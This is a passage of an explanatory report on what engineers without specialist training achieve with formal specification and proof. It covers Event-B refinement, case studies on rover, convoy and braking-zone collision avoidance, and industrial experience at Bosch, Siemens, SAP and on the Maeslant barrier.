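# What non-specialist engineers achieve with formal specification and proof

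## What formal specification, refinement and proof ask of an engineer

Formal specification means stating in mathematical notation what a system must do or must never do. Formal proof, in software, is machine-checked reasoning which shows that a design or program meets such a statement. Both have been used successfully in industries where failure is expensive. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, list parts of the code of the Airbus A380, railway signalling, the control systems of the Maeslant storm surge barrier in the Netherlands and Amazon's cloud services. They also observe that the techniques are still not a routine part of software development, and that many of these successes depended on a single academic researcher who pushed for the project and adapted the tools to it. It is therefore still unclear what an ordinary engineering team can do with little training and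 little money.

### A track section for one robot

In Event-B, engineers model a system as events that change a state, then add detail in steps they prove correct. For example, robots in a warehouse might share a track with one section that may hold at most one robot, because two would collide there. An Event-B model of that section needs one variable, n, the number of robots inside. It starts at 0, the event "enter" adds one, and the event "leave" subtracts one.

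The rule for the section is n ≤ 1. This is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. In the model it becomes an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. An engineer can establish it without listing every possible sequence of arrivals and departures. *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method* (Hoang, 2013) explains that invariants are proved by induction: the condition must hold at the start, and every event that begins in a state where it holds must end in a state where it still holds.

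From the model and the invariant a tool generates proof obligations, single logical statements that somebody or something must prove before the model counts as correct. For "enter" as it stands, the obligation is

```
n ∈ ℕ,  n ≤ 1   ⊢   n + 1 ≤ 1
```

The hypotheses, to the left of the turnstile (⊢), describe the state before the event. The goal, to the right, is the invariant with the new value of n substituted. The goal does not follow from the hypotheses, because when n is 1 both hypotheses are true but the goal becomes 2 ≤ 1, which is false.

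What the model lacks is a guard, a condition that must be true for an event to occur. Give "enter" the guard n = 0 and the obligation becomes

```
n ∈ ℕ,  n ≤ 1,  n = 0   ⊢   n + 1 ≤ 1
```

Now 0 can replace n in the goal, which reduces it to 1 ≤ 1 and completes the proof. "Leave" also needs a guard, n = 1, because without it the count could go from 0 to −1.

Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created Event-B, teaches the method with a similar but larger example. In *Controlling Cars on a Bridge*, cars cross a one-way bridge to an island, and the bridge and island together may hold at most d cars. His first version has no guards, and two of its four proof obligations fail. With n as the number of cars on the bridge and island, the failed proofs lack the hypotheses n < d for a car coming in and 0 < n for a car going out. These are exactly the guards the events need. Abrial writes that "a failed proof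 reveals a bug". The other two proofs still hold after the guards are added, because a guard only adds a hypothesis.

An invariant alone is easy to satisfy. If the guard of "enter" were never true, n ≤ 1 would always hold, but every robot would stay outside. Abrial therefore adds an obligation to prove that at least one event can always occur. That proof also fails at first, because he had not stated that d is greater than 0. The same obligation can be proved for the track section, because a natural number no greater than 1 is either 0 or 1, so a robot can always either enter or leave.

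### From a count to a sensor

A controller cannot read n off the world. It reads a sensor, so the next model replaces the count by an occupancy flag, occ. This is a refinement: the engineer adds detail to a model and proves the result consistent with the step before. The proof needs a linking invariant (most Event-B texts call it a gluing invariant), which ties the old variable to the new one:

```
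occ = TRUE  ⇔  n = 1
```

The new "enter" has the guard occ = FALSE and sets occ to TRUE. For it to count as a refinement of the old "enter", its guard must imply the old guard, a condition that Hoang calls guard strengthening:

```
n ∈ ℕ,  n ≤ 1,  (occ = TRUE ⇔ n = 1),  occ = FALSE   ⊢   n = 0
```

The flag is FALSE, so by the linking invariant n is not 1. Since n is a natural number and at most 1, it must be 0, which was the goal. The event must also preserve the linking invariant, and it does, because afterwards occ is TRUE and n is 0 + 1. The bound n ≤ 1 therefore holds in the new model without a second proof.

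Without the linking invariant, the argument fails because nothing connects the flag to the count. A tool quickly reveals such a gap. *Rodin* (Abrial, Butler and colleagues, 2009), a paper on the software most Event-B users work in, models people entering and leaving a building. The model starts with two sets, the people inside and the people outside, and then replaces both with one status, IN or OUT, for each registered user. The tool reports that it cannot prove that a user with status OUT belongs to the set of people outside. Adding this unproved obligation, almost symbol for symbol, as the missing invariant lets the tool complete the proof automatically.

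But suppose the sensor lags by half a second. A robot enters, so n is 1, while the flag still reads FALSE. The linking invariant no longer holds on the actual track, and the controller admits a second robot, which collides with the first. The proof is still valid, because it showed that a FALSE flag means an empty section only *if* the flag matches the count. In the model, "enter" changes n and occ at the same instant, but real sensors take time to respond.

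Models of control systems deal with this gap in different ways. *Control Systems using Event-B* (Hudon and Hoang, 2011), which models a railway signalling system, lists among its numbered assumptions about the environment that the sensors reflect the current status of the components. This takes one line and leaves the check to whoever chooses and installs the sensors. *Towards a Cookbook for Modelling and Refinement of Control Problems* (Butler, 2009) separates the physical quantity from the controller's copy of it and adds a marker for whether the copy is up to date. The linking invariant holds only while the marker is true. Proving it requires the assumption that the environment does not change between the reading and the controller's decision, which the model includes as an extra guard on the physical events. The guard constrains only the model, so somebody still has to find out whether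 real robots behave that way.

Abrial goes furthest. In the last refinement of *Controlling Cars on a Bridge*, he keeps two sets of counts, the physical numbers of cars and the controller's slightly outdated ones, and lets them differ by one while a sensor message is on its way. He then proves that the physical cars respect the limit and the one-way rule despite the delay. The proof still assumes that the controller deals with each message before the next car reaches the same sensor, and he notes that this has to be checked at installation. Replacing a hidden false assumption with an explicit requirement on speed is a real gain, but it takes a lot of work. The first model of the bridge has two invariants, and the last refinement adds thirty-four.

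### Five different skills

The algebra above is the easy part of the method. Even this toy example requires several abilities, and an engineer may be much better at some of them than at others.

Engineers have to choose what to state. The finished statements are often short. *An Introduction to Using Event-B for Cyber-Physical System Specification and Design* (2014) gives the rules that an aircraft's landing gear retracts only while its door is open, and that the signal for a railway route is green only if every block of the route is unoccupied. Deriving such statements from a set of requirements is harder. Huisman and colleagues argue that only programmers trained in requirements engineering can do it properly, and that they must keep going back to the client. In the doctoral thesis *From Requirement Document to Formal Modelling and Decomposition of Control Systems*, Yeganefard finds the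 step from informal text to Event-B difficult enough to need intermediate stages. The engineer first sorts the requirements by the kind of quantity they concern, such as what the controller monitors or what an operator commands. Abrial's requirements for the bridge were written for teaching and fit on two pages, yet he discovers along the way that he has left out two, that the system should never get stuck and that the controller should keep up with the cars.

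Then the engineer has to choose the level of detail. Abrial's first model contains no traffic lights or sensors, and doesn't even represent the bridge separately. IMDEA Software (2023) likewise starts with only the number of clients in a course example about a supermarket that allows at most one client per checkout desk, and warns that too much detail at the start may make refinement impossible. For example, if the first model of the track section had also required robots to enter in order of arrival, a later design that lets a loaded robot go first would contradict it, and the refinement could not be proved. A model can also be too narrow. The Event-B wiki's *IUML-B Modelling a control system* recommends modelling the whole system and not just the controller, because a property such as "never two robots inside" concerns robots, and the controller's variables are only a record of them.

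The small example is most misleading about the difficulty of finding invariants, because its linking invariant is obvious. When Abrial adds traffic lights to the bridge, the failed proofs expose four errors. To repair them he corrects four events, introduces two more variables and adds several invariants. One of the errors allowed the lights to keep changing colour forever, so fast that no driver could pass. A failed proof shows where the problem is, but the engineer has to choose the fix. To fix the unguarded "enter", a hurried engineer could replace the invariant with n ≤ 2 and add the guard n ≤ 1. Every proof obligation would then succeed, but the model would permit the collision it was meant to exclude.

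Guiding a proof means supplying what the automatic prover did not find, perhaps an intermediate statement or a split into cases. Small models hardly need this. Rodin proves all fourteen obligations of Abrial and colleagues' building model, before refinement, without help. But they add that an unproved obligation does not necessarily indicate an error, because the prover may be too weak to prove a true statement. This is awkward for a beginner, who must decide whether the goal is false or only hard to prove. If he decides wrongly, he spends a day trying to prove a false statement, or damages a correct model to make the proof succeed.

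Finally, validation means checking that the specification says what people want, which proof cannot do. Suppose the specification doesn't count a robot as inside a section when only half of it has crossed the line. Then n stays at 0, the next robot may enter, and the two can touch without violating anything in the model. A robot with a long load can cause the same problem in the neighbouring section. The Event-B wiki recommends animation, which means stepping through the model's events on a screen with the people who will own the system, so that they can judge the controller and the assumptions about its environment. An engineer who has spent years around the actual robots is probably better at this than a logician, even without specialist training in formal methods.

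### What the tools demand and what they guarantee

How much of each skill a team needs depends on the tool. Huisman and colleagues describe the usual trade-off, in which stronger guarantees take more work.

A model checker is a tool that searches the states of a model for one that breaks a stated property. The user writes the model and the property, but no proof. Given the unguarded "enter", the checker returns a readable run in which one robot enters, then another, and n becomes 2. With the guards in place, it visits the two reachable states and reports no violation. The search normally has to be finite, so a check of five track sections and eight robots is conclusive only for those numbers. An engineer who wants to know about six sections must run it again, and eventually the number of states becomes too large for the machine. Properties of the form "something good eventually happens" also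 surprise newcomers. In Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, a tutorial for a specification language that Amazon has used, a program that manages servers looks certain to take one offline eventually, but the checker finds a run in which the program crashes and nothing happens afterwards. That run breaks no invariant, because it never reaches a bad state.

Automated verifiers such as Dafny, SPARK, Verus and Frama-C work on program code. The programmer adds annotations that state what a function requires and guarantees, and the tool tries to prove automatically that the code respects them. For the track section, the function "enter" would require n = 0 and guarantee n = 1, and the tool would reject any call from a place where the section might be occupied. A successful proof applies to the code itself and covers every possible input, but it establishes only what the annotations state. When the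 tool can't complete a proof, the programmer faces the beginner's dilemma of the unproved obligation again, and usually has to find a missing annotation, such as a loop invariant.

With a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, the user states the theorem and builds the proof, and the machine checks each step. Proof assistants can handle almost anything that mathematics can express, such as a track with any number of sections and robots. They also give the strongest guarantee, because it rests on a comparatively small piece of checking software. But they require the most from their users. Abrial and colleagues judged that reasoning about system models with general-purpose provers takes a lot of expert knowledge, because the user has to translate between the modelling notation and the prover's own logic and state the proof obligations by hand. They were presenting a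 rival tool and judging the provers of 2009, so their verdict should carry less weight today than their reasons for it.

Rodin falls between these families. It generates the obligations, proves what it can and offers an interactive prover for the rest. It also eases proof maintenance, the work of repairing proofs after a change, by keeping an old proof if its goal and the hypotheses it used haven't changed. But it verifies only a model, so a programmer who implements the track controller by hand can still type the wrong comparison.

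### Who counts as a non-specialist

A non-specialist engineer is a working engineer with no earlier practice in formal proof, whose training in it took days or months, not years. An example of short training is the two-day course held in Bucharest in July 2010 by DEPLOY, a European project to bring such methods into companies. The course's 284 slides, *Controlling Cars on a Bridge* (Abrial, 2010), go from the requirements of the bridge to the third refinement. Someone who sat through them has met nearly every concept explained above, but has hardly had enough practice to use them alone. The definition includes the development engineers in *Event-B at Work*, who started with no knowledge of Event-B and modelled the anti-collision function of a small rolling robot, but excludes verification researchers employed by a company. Many teams are mixed, and where a specialist worked with the engineers,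 part of the result is due to the specialist.

A tight budget means person-weeks or person-months of work for the specification and proofs together. Projects that took many person-years can show what is possible, but an ordinary team could not repeat them.

The evidence on such teams is of six kinds, each with a different main weakness. Case reports come mostly from projects that went well, often with a committed researcher involved. Cost measurements rarely include a comparison with the same product built without proof, and Huisman and colleagues know of no sufficiently general study that compares development processes on the same goal. Experiments have proper comparison groups, but the subjects are mostly students and the tasks take an hour or two. Surveys and interviews record opinions, mostly from people who already use the methods. Fault studies can count only the faults that somebody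 found, and they mainly cover systems that specialists built. Trials of AI proof tools usually give the tool a specification that someone else wrote.

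## Three projects that set out to prove that a vehicle does not collide

A team of engineers in Toulouse who were new to Event-B used it to try to prove that a small rover does not collide. A research group in Nancy used the same method for convoys of driverless cars, and another in Bremen used the proof assistant Isabelle for robots that have to brake in front of an obstacle. All three finished their main proofs, but each proof concerns a different kind of collision and depends on different assumptions.

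### A rover specified by newcomers to Event-B

The rover, TwIRTee, is a small three-wheeled robot. IRT Saint-Exupéry, a research institute in Toulouse, uses it to try out development methods for aircraft, spacecraft and cars. Each rover follows a grey line on the floor through a series of waypoints sent by a supervision station (Ge, Dieumegard and colleagues, 2016, *From Event-B to Verified C via HLL*). Several identical rovers share the lines, so each has a function to protect against collisions. In *Event-B at Work*, three engineers, Arnaud Dieumegard, Ning Ge and Eric Jenn, describe how they learned Event-B by specifying this function, from high-level requirements down to a software specification.

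The main requirement is that a rover may not come too close to another or enter a stretch of line too soon after another has used it. The protection function mostly achieves this by slowing the rover down, and in a few cases by sending it on a simple avoidance path. It decides using a map, the rover's own position and the positions of all other rovers, which the supervision station transmits. The requirement is much harder to state than the rule for the track section, where a count of robots was enough, because the model now needs positions, speeds and decelerations.

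The engineers simplified these quantities by giving them only discrete values, not real or floating-point numbers. The finished model has 15 variables, 18 events with 74 guards, and 79 invariants, and its last refinement is 243 lines long. It also has 40 axioms, which describe fixed things such as constants and which the tool accepts without proof. If an axiom gave a shorter braking distance than the real rover needs, every proof that used it would still succeed.

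Rodin generated 634 proof obligations from this model. The automatic provers proved 626 of them, and the engineers proved the other 8 by hand. *Event-B at Work* refers to three outside solvers, Alt-Ergo, Z3 and CVC4, which are much stronger at arithmetic than the provers of Event-B's early years.

Ge and colleagues considered two kinds of property from the first section still difficult to verify in Rodin: deadlock-freeness, which means that some event can always occur, and liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. They left both for a later tool.

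For validation, *Event-B at Work* points to ScicosLab, a package for simulating physical systems, and to several tools that animate Event-B models. One of these tools is by Faqing Yang, whose work on the convoys in Nancy had shown how badly a proved model can behave.

### From Event-B through HLL to C

The last refinement specifies the software but is not yet a program. When several events are possible at once, an Event-B model does not specify which one happens, but a program needs a way to choose one. The model also describes some functions only by their results, so somebody still has to write the code for them.

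The Toulouse team went through an intermediate language called HLL (High Level Language). An HLL model runs in cycles. It gives every variable an initial value and a rule for its value in the next cycle. The track section would look like this, with "request" and "gone" as inputs from sensors:

```
I(occ) := false;
X(occ) := if   ~occ & request  then true
          elif  occ & gone     then false
          else  occ;
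```

I stands for the initial value, X for the next one, ~ for "not" and & for "and". The order of the lines is the schedule, so the program tries "enter" first, and "leave" only if "enter" is impossible. Ge and colleagues use the simplest schedule, which is the order in which the model lists the events.

A toolset called S3, which railway companies have used for years to verify signalling, then proves the invariants again for the HLL model. It relies partly on k-induction, which extends the induction that Rodin uses by assuming that the property has held for k cycles in a row instead of one. This often makes it easier to prove the property for the next cycle. For the rover, S3 proved 42 safety properties, 4 liveness properties and deadlock-freeness in four seconds. It can do this so quickly because everything in the HLL model is finite. A set, for example, becomes a fixed-length list with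 one true-or-false entry per possible member, so the result holds for a map and a fleet of a fixed size.

The next step is to check the C code, of which a generator wrote 1,200 lines and programmers wrote 600. The programmers wrote the functions for which the HLL model contains only a contract, a statement of what the result must be. The tool translates the C code back into HLL. It then reduces both versions to formulas that contain only true-or-false variables and three operators, and proves that they give the same outputs for every possible input. Different teams wrote the two translators for this step in different programming languages, so the same bug is unlikely to occur in both. The tool compares each handwritten function with its contract. The whole check took three seconds for the rover, and it would catch the error from the first section, in which a programmer types the wrong comparison.

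But the schedule can make a system useless without violating any safety property. Ge and colleagues explain their method with a pedestrian crossing, where the lights for cars and pedestrians must never both be green. The first event in their list turns the pedestrian light green, and it may occur whenever the car light isn't green. The car light starts red. Tracing the printed C code by hand shows that the first event occurs in every cycle and the others never do, so the pedestrian light stays green and the cars wait forever. The safety rule holds, and so does deadlock-freeness, because an event can always occur. Only a liveness property, such as "the cars eventually get a green light", would reveal the problem. The rover has four properties of this kind, but they are enough only if the engineers thought of the right ones.

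### What the rover's figures leave out

The tools proved almost 99 percent of the 634 obligations automatically, but that figure describes the finished model and doesn't show how much work a beginner would need to get there. Ge and colleagues count events, proofs and lines of code, but report no hours or failed attempts. If an engineer spent three days looking for a missing invariant, added it, and the prover then succeeded by itself, the figures would show only one more automatic proof. Ge and colleagues also had not finished the translator from Event-B to HLL, so another team could not have repeated the process fully automatically.

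Discrete values create another gap between the model and the real rover. If positions are rounded down to whole decimetres, rovers at 9.9 and 10.0 decimetres are one decimetre apart in the model but one centimetre apart on the floor. Engineers can add a margin to the required distance to allow for this, but they have to choose its size themselves, because a proof about whole numbers doesn't establish how large it must be. S3 can reason about floating-point numbers, which would have helped, but the rover model doesn't use them.

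Some events in the model describe things that the software doesn't do, such as a change in a measured position. In the C code, these become short functions that read a value from outside. There is nothing to compare these functions with, so Ge and colleagues exclude them from the equivalence proof and leave them to be checked by other means. The error from the sensor that lags by half a second would enter through these functions.

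The biggest qualification concerns who the engineers were and whom they worked with. Ge was on secondment from Systerel, the company that maintains S3, and Jenn from Thales Avionics. Laurent Voisin of Systerel, the fourth author of the 2016 paper, had earlier co-written the definition of Event-B's mathematical language. The acknowledgements list three more people at Systerel. Two of them worked with Ge and Jenn on *Formal verification of a rover anti-collision system*, a separate study that used S3 to verify the same function at the system, software and code levels. Dieumegard and Jenn also worked with three academics on *Stepwise formal modeling and verification of Self-Adaptive systems with Event-B*, which presents a refinement strategy and modelling patterns for the rover.

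The engineers were new to Event-B, but at least one of them came from a company whose business is formal verification, and they could ask some of the best experts for help. Their result is good evidence that beginners can specify a function of this size with expert help, but weak evidence about what a team could do with only the manual.

The proof shows that the protection function maintains the separations in the invariants if the map is accurate, the station reports every other rover correctly and in time, and the rover slows down as the model assumes. The function cannot protect a rover from another one that the station has lost track of.

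### A convoy that collided after the proof had succeeded

The Nancy group worked on platooning, in which driverless cars follow each other closely in a line, with no mechanical link. Yang and Jacquot (2011), in *Scaling Up with Event-B*, took an existing control algorithm that worked in practice and tried to prove it safe, because a car on a public road would need certification. In this algorithm, each car senses the distance and speed of the car in front and sets its own acceleration, without communicating with the others.

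In the first model, the cars move along a straight line. One invariant is that the distance between neighbouring cars is always greater than zero, and the group proved that every event preserves it. They then programmed a simulation of exactly this model, and the cars collided.

The contradiction puzzled the group for a long time. The cause was a deadlock, since in some states no event had a true guard. In Event-B nothing happens in such a state, so the distance doesn't change and the invariant remains true. But a real car keeps rolling when its controller stops, and hits the car in front. Although the induction was valid, the model was wrong because time in it stopped when the controller did. The group found the values that led to deadlock by animating the model, and then proved deadlock-freeness as an additional theorem.

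This project is the most useful of the three for a beginner. Every proof obligation that the tool generated gave the answer the group wanted, but the group learned from a simulation that they had left one out. Abrial includes the missing obligation in his bridge example, but Rodin does not generate it, so an engineer has to know that it matters.

The first model's second fault came from integer arithmetic. The provers available to Yang and Jacquot could handle only integers, and integer division drops the remainder. As a result, a × (b ÷ c) often differs from (a × b) ÷ c, although the two are always equal for real numbers. For example, with integers, 2 × (1 ÷ 2) is 0, while (2 × 1) ÷ 2 is 1. Rodin lets a user mark an obligation as "reviewed", which means that a person has looked at it and accepted it without a proof. The first model had four such obligations, and two of them could not be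 proved because they depended on this false equality. A beginner who assumes that the statement is obviously true and the prover is too weak to prove it would make the same mistake.

They removed the problem by rewriting the formula for a car that reaches its top speed partway through a time step. For a top speed of 10, a current speed of 7 and an acceleration of 4, the original and the replacement are:

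```
original:      10 − (3 × 3) ÷ (2 × 4)
replacement:   (3 × 3) ÷ (2 × 4)  +  7 × (3 ÷ 4)  +  10 × (1 − 3 ÷ 4)
```

With real numbers both formulas give 8.875, so Yang and Jacquot call them equivalent. With integers the original gives 9 but the replacement gives 11, because 3 ÷ 4 becomes 0. A car driving at top speed for the whole step could not travel as far as 11. The obligations now succeed, but at least for these numbers the printed replacement describes the car's movement less accurately than the original. Choosing a formula to suit the prover therefore also changes the physics, and somebody has to check that change.

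### From a straight line to a plane

The second model lets the cars drive on a plane. Each car now has a heading and a curvature as well as a position and speed, and its new position depends on integrals of sines and cosines. Integers are a poor fit for this, since the only whole numbers that a sine can equal are −1, 0 and 1. Yang and Jacquot therefore multiplied the functions by a large constant µ. With µ = 1,000, the cosine of 60 degrees becomes 500 instead of 0.5. The provers also knew no trigonometry, so the group replaced the functions with the first terms of their series:

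```
cos β ≈ 1 − β²/2          sin β ≈ β − β³/6
```

After that the provers had only ordinary arithmetic to do, but because they had no rules for sines, they could no longer detect a mistake in the trigonometry. The printed rule for updating the sine of a car's heading should follow the formula sin(θ + β) = sin θ cos β + cos θ sin β, but it has a minus sign in place of the plus. This may be only a misprint, but if the same error were in the model, the provers would not detect it.

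The group planned the second model on the structure of the first, with one abstract model and four refinements. The second model was still considerably larger, mainly because limits on speed and curvature multiply the cases. A car's speed can be below, within or above its limits, which gives three events for one movement, and nine once curvature has limits too.

| | Rover | Convoy on a line, revised | Convoy on a plane |
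|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 18 | 15 | 39 |
| Invariants | 79 | 17 | 29 |
| Proof obligations | 634 | 233 | 920 |
| Proved automatically | 626 (99%) | 196 (84%) | 743 (81%) |
| Proved by hand | 8 | 36 | 177 |
| Accepted after review | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rover, with its simplified quantities, needed 8 manual proofs, and the convoy, with its curves, needed 177, which shows how much the amount of manual proof depends on the mathematics of the problem. The convoy models multiply and divide changing quantities, which is hard for automatic provers. The rover team also worked about five years later, with newer solvers. Given these differences, the counts do not show that the beginners in Toulouse were better at proof than the researchers in Nancy.

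Proving deadlock-freeness became a practical problem when the cars moved on a plane instead of a straight line. The proof requires joining the guards of all events with "or" and showing that the resulting formula is always true. For the third of the five straight-line models, this formula had about 42 lines. For the last refinement on the plane it would have had about 390, and Yang and Jacquot had no tool that could build it. They would have had to copy and paste it together, and they judged the risk of an unnoticed error too high to trust the result. They also tried two animators, but neither could handle states with six coordinates per car. For the more realistic model they therefore had neither the deadlock-freeness proof nor the animation that they had used to find and repair the collisions in the simpler one.

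Their proof for the plane shows that a car following another in the same convoy keeps a positive distance from it whenever an event of the model occurs. The proof assumes that all sensors and actuators are perfect, all controllers run in step, and the cars only drive forwards on a track that never crosses itself. The leading car has a different controller, which the model does not cover. The proof also excludes collisions with another convoy or an obstacle, which Yang and Jacquot leave to the leading car and to separate emergency systems.

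### A braking zone that passed certification

The Bremen group, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), chose a narrower problem and took it further. Walter, Täubig and Lüth, in *Experiences in Applying Formal Verification in Robotics*, describe SAMS, a project on a safety function for robots and driverless transport vehicles. The function computes the area that the vehicle would sweep if it braked now, called the safety zone. A laser scanner checks whether there is anything in the zone, and if so the vehicle stops. With v for the forward speed and ω for the rate of turning, the property to prove is

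```
braking-area(v, ω)  ⊆  safety-zone
```

In words, no part of the vehicle leaves the zone between the moment of measurement and the moment it stands still.

The function first takes the lowest and highest values that v and ω might have, so that errors of measurement are part of the calculation from the beginning. For each of the four combinations, it computes how far the vehicle will travel before it stops and how far it will turn on the way. This includes the delay before the brakes act. From the extreme values it computes a set of points around the path of the vehicle's outline, and encloses them in the smallest convex shape that contains them all, as a rubber band would. Finally it widens this shape on all sides by a buffer q, to cover the approximations and every movement between the extremes:

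```
q = 1/6 · (Δα/2)² · s  +  (1 − cos(Δα/2)) · R
```

Δα is the uncertainty in the turning angle, s the longest distance the vehicle may travel, and R the distance from its reference point to the furthest point of its outline. If s is 2 metres, R is 0.5 metres and Δα is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the buffer q is about 6 millimetres. An engineer could easily add a buffer of this size by guesswork, but the proof shows that it is always enough.

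Isabelle supports reasoning about real numbers, sines and convex shapes, so the Bremen group could take definitions almost unchanged from textbooks and did not need Nancy's scaling tricks. They also proved that the C functions meet specifications written in the same geometrical terms. But their tool treats the numbers in the program as exact, whereas a computer rounds floating-point numbers and limits the size of integers, so they also tested the functions for overflow and accumulated rounding errors.

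The proofs changed the design. At first the specification required an emergency stop whenever the vehicle exceeded the highest speed at which its braking distance had been measured. In practice vehicles occasionally go slightly over that speed, and stopping each time would have made them useless. The group decided to estimate a safe braking distance for these speeds instead. They chose a quadratic formula, but could not prove the required properties with it and had to replace it with a cubic one.

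No proof could show that the function was useful. A zone that is too large is safe, but it may prevent the robot from driving through a door. Walter and colleagues checked usefulness by simulation and by running early versions on real vehicles, and went back to the specification when the zone hindered the vehicle.

The certification authority TÜV Süd accepted that both the function and the proof tool met the software requirements of the standard IEC 61508-3 for safety integrity level (SIL) 3, the second highest of four levels. The reviewers were more open to interactive proof than the group had expected. Functions with a completed proof needed no further functional tests. As part of its case for Isabelle, the group estimated that people had used it seriously for about two million hours.

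SAMS is a specialist project, with a research team that built its own specification language for C, but a researcher with a good mathematical background and no previous knowledge of Isabelle developed the geometrical theory behind its proofs in about five months. The theory has about 110 definitions and 510 lemmas and theorems, and was largely new work. Walter and colleagues take this as evidence that mathematics is the main requirement and the tool a minor one. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one person in a team of experts, but it suggests that an engineer who is comfortable with proofs on paper could become productive in months. Proving the code was a separate and labour-intensive task. Moving a few statements around often broke the proofs even when the program still did the same thing, and somebody then had to repair them by hand.

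### Which collisions each proof covers

The SAMS function handles a crate left in the vehicle's path, provided that the scanner detects it. The rover's function accounts only for other rovers, because the station reports nothing else, and the convoy model excludes obstacles.

If a second vehicle driving towards the first replaces the crate, the coverage is reversed. The SAMS proof applies only to obstacles that stand still. A vehicle can stop inside its safety zone and still be hit by something that drives into it. The rover's function is designed for other moving rovers whose positions the station knows. The convoy model covers only cars that follow each other in the same direction.

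The SAMS guarantee would also fail on a wet floor if nobody had measured the brakes on one. Walter and colleagues assume that the vehicle brakes equally well at all times and places, and that its steering stays fixed until it stops. SAMS tolerates any measurement error that stays within the stated range of speeds, while the convoy model assumes none.

The other two projects only partly settle the assumption that caused trouble for the Nancy group, that the controller always reacts. The Toulouse team proved that the rover's model never deadlocks, but they compared the outputs of the model and the C code, not the time needed to compute them. Walter and colleagues leave execution time to other tools. Both proofs would still hold if the controller produced a correct output only after the vehicle had reached the obstacle.

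## Reports from companies that trained their own engineers

The rover team in Toulouse could ask a verification company for help. Several other companies have taught formal methods to existing staff and described how it went. The largest attempt was DEPLOY, an EU-funded project that ran from February 2008 to April 2012 and brought Event-B to Bosch, Siemens, Space Systems Finland and the business software company SAP. Romanovsky and Jones (2012) write in *D43 JD3 — Final Assessment and Integration Results* that each company was to use formal methods in developing real products and become self-sufficient in them before the project ended.

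Until then the companies had far more help than an ordinary firm could expect. The four companies had ten technology providers, according to Romanovsky and Thomas's book about the project, *Industrial Deployment of System Engineering Methods* (2013). The providers included Systerel, the company that also helped the rover team, and universities that worked on Rodin.

### Bosch's cruise control and start/stop system

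According to a DEPLOY newsletter, Bosch's staff began the project with a background in software engineering but no particular knowledge of Event-B or Rodin. They first modelled an on/off switch and a push button, and later switches with more positions. Then they modelled a cruise control, which must switch off when the driver asks or when the system has a fault. Their last model was of a start/stop system, which turns the engine off at a red light and on again when the driver presses the clutch.

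The group found that they could not go from the requirements document to the Event-B model in one step. For the cruise control, they first related the requirements to the parts of the world they concern, in diagrams called Problem Frames. They spent about 300 working hours restructuring and improving the requirements, and reduced the number of requirements by more than 40 percent. Writing the Event-B model still took about four months. For the start/stop system, they added another step, describing the behaviour as state machines in a notation called RSML. Turning these into Event-B events was mostly translation and took six weeks.

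Romanovsky and Jones credit part of this improvement to the state machines. The comparison can't show how large that part is, because the start/stop system was a different product and the group had more practice by then. The six weeks cover only the Event-B model, so they exclude the proofs and apparently also the time spent drawing the state machines. The figures can't be used to calculate a cost either, because they appear to be calendar days and don't show how many people worked on each model.

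Rodin generated 4,215 proof obligations for the start/stop system and proved about 90 percent of them automatically. Of the 425 that needed a person, 400 took less than a minute each, 12 took less than an hour and 13 took more. The first 412 took less than 19 hours altogether, so the total time depended almost entirely on the last 13, which have no upper limit and could each have taken an afternoon or two weeks. Bosch concluded that proving a system of this size is feasible in principle.

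The group was less satisfied with the tool, Rodin. It had improved a lot during the project, and its developers had responded quickly to requests. But it was too slow even for the start/stop system, which was small for an industrial application. It also crashed several times, mainly because of plug-ins, and had little support for colleagues working on a model in parallel. After four years in the same project as Rodin's developers, Bosch therefore judged that the tool was not yet mature enough for industrial use. The company remained interested in the subject and later ran a user study on formal specifications.

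### What the other three partners used it for

The Event-B wiki's *Industrial Projects* records that Siemens worked on train control and signalling. By 2012 Siemens was using one tool from the project, ProB, in its own work to validate railway data. ProB animates and checks models, and it did not require anyone to write a proof. Signalling software relies on data about each line, such as its track layout, and somebody has to check that these data have the properties the software assumes. An engineer can state such a property and let ProB look for a violation. This is the clearest case of continued use, and specialists stayed involved in it. The Siemens chapter in Romanovsky and Thomas describes this use of ProB, and two of its five authors come from the University of Düsseldorf, where researchers develop the tool.

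Space Systems Finland modelled software requirements for two instruments on BepiColombo, a probe to Mercury, and later a system that controls a spacecraft's attitude and orbit. According to the company's slides, the team was to finish its training in Event-B by December 2008, the same month that the complete software specification and the first official build were due, so the engineers could hardly have used the training to write the specification. Universities also did some of the modelling in this field. *D15.5 Final Dissemination/Exploitation Report* (Lecomte, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2012) lists an Event-B study of a spacecraft system by three researchers from Southampton.

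SAP analysed choreographies, which are agreed sequences of messages between business programs. One question is whether the programs can keep to the agreed sequence when each sees only its own messages. In Event-B this is a question of refinement, which requires a linking invariant, and finding invariants is one of the hardest skills for a beginner. SAP's answer was to generate them automatically, the subject of a paper by Kozyura and SAP's Roth in *First Deploy Technical Workshop* (edited by Jastram, Laibinis and colleagues, 2010). This is possible because all choreography models have a similar structure, so the approach would be harder to copy for a company whose models differ more from each other.

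DEPLOY also offered training and consultancy to three smaller firms. One of them, Critical Software Technologies, received an on-site course from the University of Southampton in 2010 and then used the method to analyse the requirements of a secondary flight display. Outside the project, industrial use seems to have remained limited. More than 200 people answered the organisers' survey of Rodin users, and Lecomte and colleagues report that the typical user was an academic doing research.

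### Learning to read and write specifications

The control system of the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam is a better test of ordinary engineers, because the people who built it knew software engineering but had hardly any experience of formal methods. The system automatically determines when to close the barrier's two floating doors. The software company CMG built it for a fixed price and by a fixed date. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) bases its account of the project on interviews with the developers.

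CMG made the formal work part of the main project, so everybody on the team had to learn it. They used Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, to describe what each function does, and Promela, the language of the model checker Spin, to describe the messages between processes. The whole system took three years and about 25 person-years, and they delivered it on time and within budget. They wrote 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of C++.

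Almost all the software engineers could read a formal specification after some training. Writing one took more training. Model checking took more still, and Chaudron and colleagues recommend giving it to people with some background in mathematics. A few team members had no affinity with formal methods and left the project. Programmers were used to filling gaps in a specification with their own interpretation, and now had to implement exactly what was written.

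Contrary to a common complaint about Z, its many symbols caused little trouble. The team had more difficulty with the freedom it allows. For the track section in the first part of this report, an engineer could write the effect of "enter" in either of these ways, where n′ is the new value of n:

```
n′ = n + 1
n′ − n = 1
```

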